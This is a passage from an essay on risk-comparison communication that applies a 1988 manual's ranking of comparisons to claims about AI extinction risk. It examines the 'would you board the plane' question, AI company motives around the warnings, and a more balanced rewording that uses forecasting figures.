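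Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, tested that prediction on more than 200 people in New Jersey. He repeated the original scenario and added one in which the danger was local and the townspeople were in conflict with the factory and did not know the manager. The original scenario gave the same result as before, and the new one did not produce the manual's ranking either.

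Johnson also checked whether the manual's ranking held among the people most likely to share it. He asked whether the scenario had made them angry, whether they lived near industry, whether they worried about industrial risks or often worried about the long-term effects of pollution, and whether people in their town were angry about it. None of these answers predicted agreement with the manual. More than half of the ratings across all the comparisons were positive, so people disliked comparisons less than the experts had assumed.

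Both studies used the same 14 statements, with only one example of each kind of comparison, so a clumsy sentence could make a good kind look bad. The participants were also answering a questionnaire about an imaginary factory, and someone who approves of a sentence on paper might still be furious to hear it from the manager of the factory next door. These are reasons to do a better test, but they don't make the manual's order any more likely to be right.

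The explanation for the resentment has held up better than the ranking. The unrelated comparison that did so well came with a disclaimer that it was meant only to give "some perspective on the size of the risk." Roth and colleagues suggested that it succeeded because it didn't argue that people should accept the risk. Slovic and colleagues agreed, and cited their asbestos trial, in which a critic undid the effect of the company's comparison by attacking that argument.

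If this explanation is right, a speaker's purpose in using a comparison may matter more than the kind of comparison. But the explanation is a guess made after the results were known. To test it, researchers would have to give some people the comparison with the disclaimer and others the same comparison without it, which neither study did.

Johnson also found that people's rankings of the comparisons varied widely, so he doubts that any single ranking could be right. A plant manager speaking to 50 neighbours, or a campaigner speaking on television, can therefore expect some people to find a comparison helpful and others insulting.

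### Where the AI comparisons would fall

The manual's ranks can also be applied to comparisons about AI:

| Rank | Kind of comparison | AI example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Different estimates of the same risk | AI specialists put extinction by 2100 at 3%, superforecasters at 0.38% | Gives no reason to believe one estimate over the other |
| First | A safety standard | 10% over a decade averages about 1% a year, 100 times a US limit for damage to a reactor's core | The limit is for a different danger |
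| Second | Acting and not acting | In Charles Jones's main case, heavy spending on safety cuts the risk over ten years from 1% to 0.67% | The figures are assumptions |
| Fourth | Risk and benefit | By Nick Bostrom's simplest calculation, a 10% risk of death is worth taking for four and a half more years of life | Some people would gain much more than others |
| Fifth | An unrelated risk | Would you board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing? | Leaves out consent, benefits and alternatives |

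This table only applies the manual to AI comparisons. Nobody appears to have tested whether people prefer the comparisons at the top to those at the bottom, and the two studies of chemical risks give little reason to expect that they do. The ranks are more useful as a guide to relevance, since people generally learn more about the decision they face from the comparisons near the top.

The safety standard only partly deserves its high rank. The manual's examples use limits that regulators set for the pollutant in question, but no regulator has set an acceptable level of extinction risk from AI. A speaker who borrows a nuclear limit has to argue that it suits AI. Without that argument, the limit is nearly as unrelated to AI as the risk of a plane crash.

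The 2023 statement that lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war also compares different dangers, so it would go in the fifth rank. But by the manual's reasoning it should cause less offence than the airplane comparison, because nobody chooses to be in a nuclear war and all three dangers could kill enormous numbers of people. Passengers choose to fly, and most are used to it.

An alarming comparison may offend different people from those in the manual's example. At the public meeting it describes, the manager plays down a risk people didn't choose by comparing it with one they did, which insults the people exposed to the danger. The plane question is asked on behalf of the people exposed. It is more likely to annoy someone who wants what AI might bring, such as a patient hoping for a cure, because it leaves out her reason for accepting the risk.

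Alexandra Freeman, who worked on the Cambridge COVID-19 experiments, gives newer advice in *Putting risks into context*, published in The BMJ. She thinks people usually make the mistake of comparing events that are equally likely but feel completely different. The chance of winning a lottery does not help anyone understand an equal chance of dying. She would rather compare events that feel alike but differ in probability, ideally the same outcome with and without a treatment. When that is impossible, she looks for two risks that make sense after "on the one hand" and "on the other."

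When regulators linked rare blood clots to the AstraZeneca vaccine, Freeman's team made a graphic comparing the clots with the intensive care admissions for COVID-19 that the vaccine would prevent in 16 weeks. The team drew three versions because the benefit depended on how much virus people were exposed to. Freeman says there was no direct evidence yet that this kind of comparison worked better than a list of equally likely events.

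For AI, her approach would compare a person's chance of dying because somebody builds superintelligence with that person's chance of dying if nobody does. Bostrom's heart patient faces roughly that choice, though the metaphor leaves out the healthy people who would share the danger. Like Freeman's team, a speaker would also need several versions of the comparison, because the result depends on how soon AI could cure diseases and how quickly waiting would make AI safer.

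### What the speaker stands to gain

The companies in the 1988 manual gained when people worried less, so their neighbours had good reason to distrust their reassurances. A company that calls its own product dangerous would normally be more believable, because it seems to be speaking against its own interests. But many people think AI companies benefit from such warnings, because a product that might be able to kill everyone must be very powerful, and investors will pay for powerful technology.

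Some people took Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026 as manipulation. It came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that people widely saw it as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate "fear marketing." The two interpretations conflict, since a mistake would have hurt the company and marketing would have helped it. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic planned the post.

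In reply, Axios notes that influential people in AI have been giving similar odds for years, including Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This shows that Hubinger did not invent his view to sell shares. But Amodei and Musk run AI companies, so their estimates are open to the same suspicion. Hinton is less open to it because he left Google in 2023, and so is Jacob Coxon, who is unlikely to have resigned from Anthropic in protest to promote the company.

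The warnings could also hurt the company. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on the dangers of AI. A company about to sell shares is unlikely to want the public to support such a ban. A suspicious reader could answer that milder regulation can help big companies by burdening their smaller rivals. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made a similar complaint about the industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement.

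None of this settles what Hubinger's motives were, and a sincere warning can also be good for business. A speaker's interests are a reason not to take a claim on trust, but they don't show that it is false. Suspicion about motives most weakens the engineers' version of the airplane argument, which relies on trusting the people who give the warning. The same suspicion can even strengthen the airline-chief version, because part of its objection is that a company profits from frightening people.

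Critics accuse campaigners of scaremongering, even though campaigners don't sell AI. A group that warns about a danger may attract more attention and donations when people are afraid. Marc Andreessen makes a broader version of this charge when he talks about moral panics.

The best evidence for the charge of manipulation is that some campaigners have overstated their sources. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin overstated the survey behind their 10 percent, and the Center for AI Safety did the same in the headline of its press release. These are reasons to correct the claims, but the speakers may still have been genuinely afraid. The manual's *Appendix B Tables List* recommends finding the original source of a statistic instead of copying it from somebody else.

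People who warn about a risk are often accused of wanting a world without risk. Lord Strasburger, who told the House of Lords that even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation, might well face this accusation. Fischhoff considers the evidence for it thin and notes that it is a convenient personal argument against anyone who opposes your plans. He adds that nobody has a reason to accept even a small avoidable risk unless it brings some benefit. Dismissing every warning as marketing is convenient in the same way, because the critic never has to discuss the danger.

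The manual's advice to companies would also help people who give warnings. A plant manager should admit what the company stands to gain and, instead of asking to be trusted, point to inspectors, independent experts and even his opponents' estimates, so that people can check his claims. An employee of an AI company could likewise mention the coming share sale, describe tests that outsiders can repeat and name researchers who think the risk is far lower. A campaigner could say what policy her group wants.

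*Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* recommends that when a risk really is large, a company should admit that it is serious, offer comparisons that show this, and concentrate on what it is doing about it. Hubinger admitted that the risk was serious but said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. That may have been honest, but a plant manager who told his neighbours that he had no plan for controlling a serious risk would expect them to ask why the plant was still running.

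### Rewriting the plane question

Sandman's 1993 checklist has nine questions for anyone about to use a risk comparison. He wrote it mainly for reassuring comparisons, but most of the questions also apply to alarming ones.

The first question is whether the speaker is sure of the data on both risks. The imaginary plane's 10 percent chance of crashing is certain because the speaker made it up, but the 10 percent chance of extinction from AI is somebody's opinion. The comparison can make that opinion look as certain as the invented figure.

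Sandman also asks whether the reference risk causes less outrage than the target risk, for example because it is voluntary or familiar. Boarding a plane is both. If the comparison were meant to reassure, using a risk that causes less outrage would make the speaker seem to dismiss what bothers people about the target risk. In the plane question, which is meant to warn, it makes the warning weaker than it could be, since people have more reason to object to a danger they can't decline.

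He suggests judging whether a speaker wants to inform people or "show up" opponents by checking whether the comparison includes any risks smaller than the one under discussion. A company that mentions only larger risks is probably trying to win. The equivalent test for a warning is whether the speaker ever mentions a large risk that sensible people accept, such as dangerous surgery. The plane question fails this test because it includes no such risk.

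It also fails when he asks if the comparison pre-empts the decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The listener seems free to answer either way, but the speaker's choice of example has already determined the answer, because nobody says yes to a 10 percent chance of dying on an ordinary trip.

The other questions depend more on the occasion: whether the comparison is homey or snide, whether it sounds self-serving, how well the speaker and audience get along, and whether the speaker would be irritated if someone used it on her. The last question is whether she expects the audience to resent it and, if so, whether she wants to be right or to communicate. Worried parents might welcome the plane question, while AI engineers might take it as an accusation.

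A campaigner who wanted to show the size of the risk without deciding whether it is acceptable could say something like this:

> Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a collapse that humanity never recovers from, by 2100. If their estimates were the chance of a plane crashing, 250 of every 1,000 planes would crash according to one group of especially worried people, 30 according to the typical estimate from AI specialists, about 4 according to the forecasters with the best records, and 1 according to a group of sceptics. I'm using planes only to show the size of these numbers. Whether we should take the risk also depends on what AI could do for us, who gets to decide, and what would happen if we didn't build it. My group campaigns for slower development, so I hope you'll also listen to people who disagree with us.

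The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and its later study of people with more extreme views. All of them run to 2100, but the tournament's figures are for extinction alone, while the later study also counted a collapse from which humanity could not recover, so the speaker mentions both. Using 1,000 planes throughout lets a listener see roughly how far apart the estimates are, which the original question doesn't. The disclaimer follows the wording that seemed to help in the study by Roth and colleagues, though nobody has tested it on AI.

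The rewritten version is much longer than "Would you get on that plane?" and few people would repeat it to a friend. It is also not completely neutral, because people hold planes to a strict safety standard and may apply it to AI despite a disclaimer. Airlines lose one passenger per 13.7 million boardings, so even the sceptics' figure of one crash in 1,000 flights would make flying about 13,700 times as dangerous as it is.

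The BMJ's article describes a plainer method of drawing one small picture for each member of a group and colouring in those who come to harm. A speaker could show 1,000 dots, with 250, 30, 4 or 1 of them coloured, instead of planes. Freeman recommends this kind of picture partly because it avoids the psychological effects of introducing a second risk.

A campaigner may find 1,000 dots too dull, or think her job is to persuade people rather than inform them. She can still argue that nobody should take the risk. If she makes that claim separately and gives her reasons, someone who wants what AI might bring can answer them. That is hard to do when the only question is whether to board a plane.
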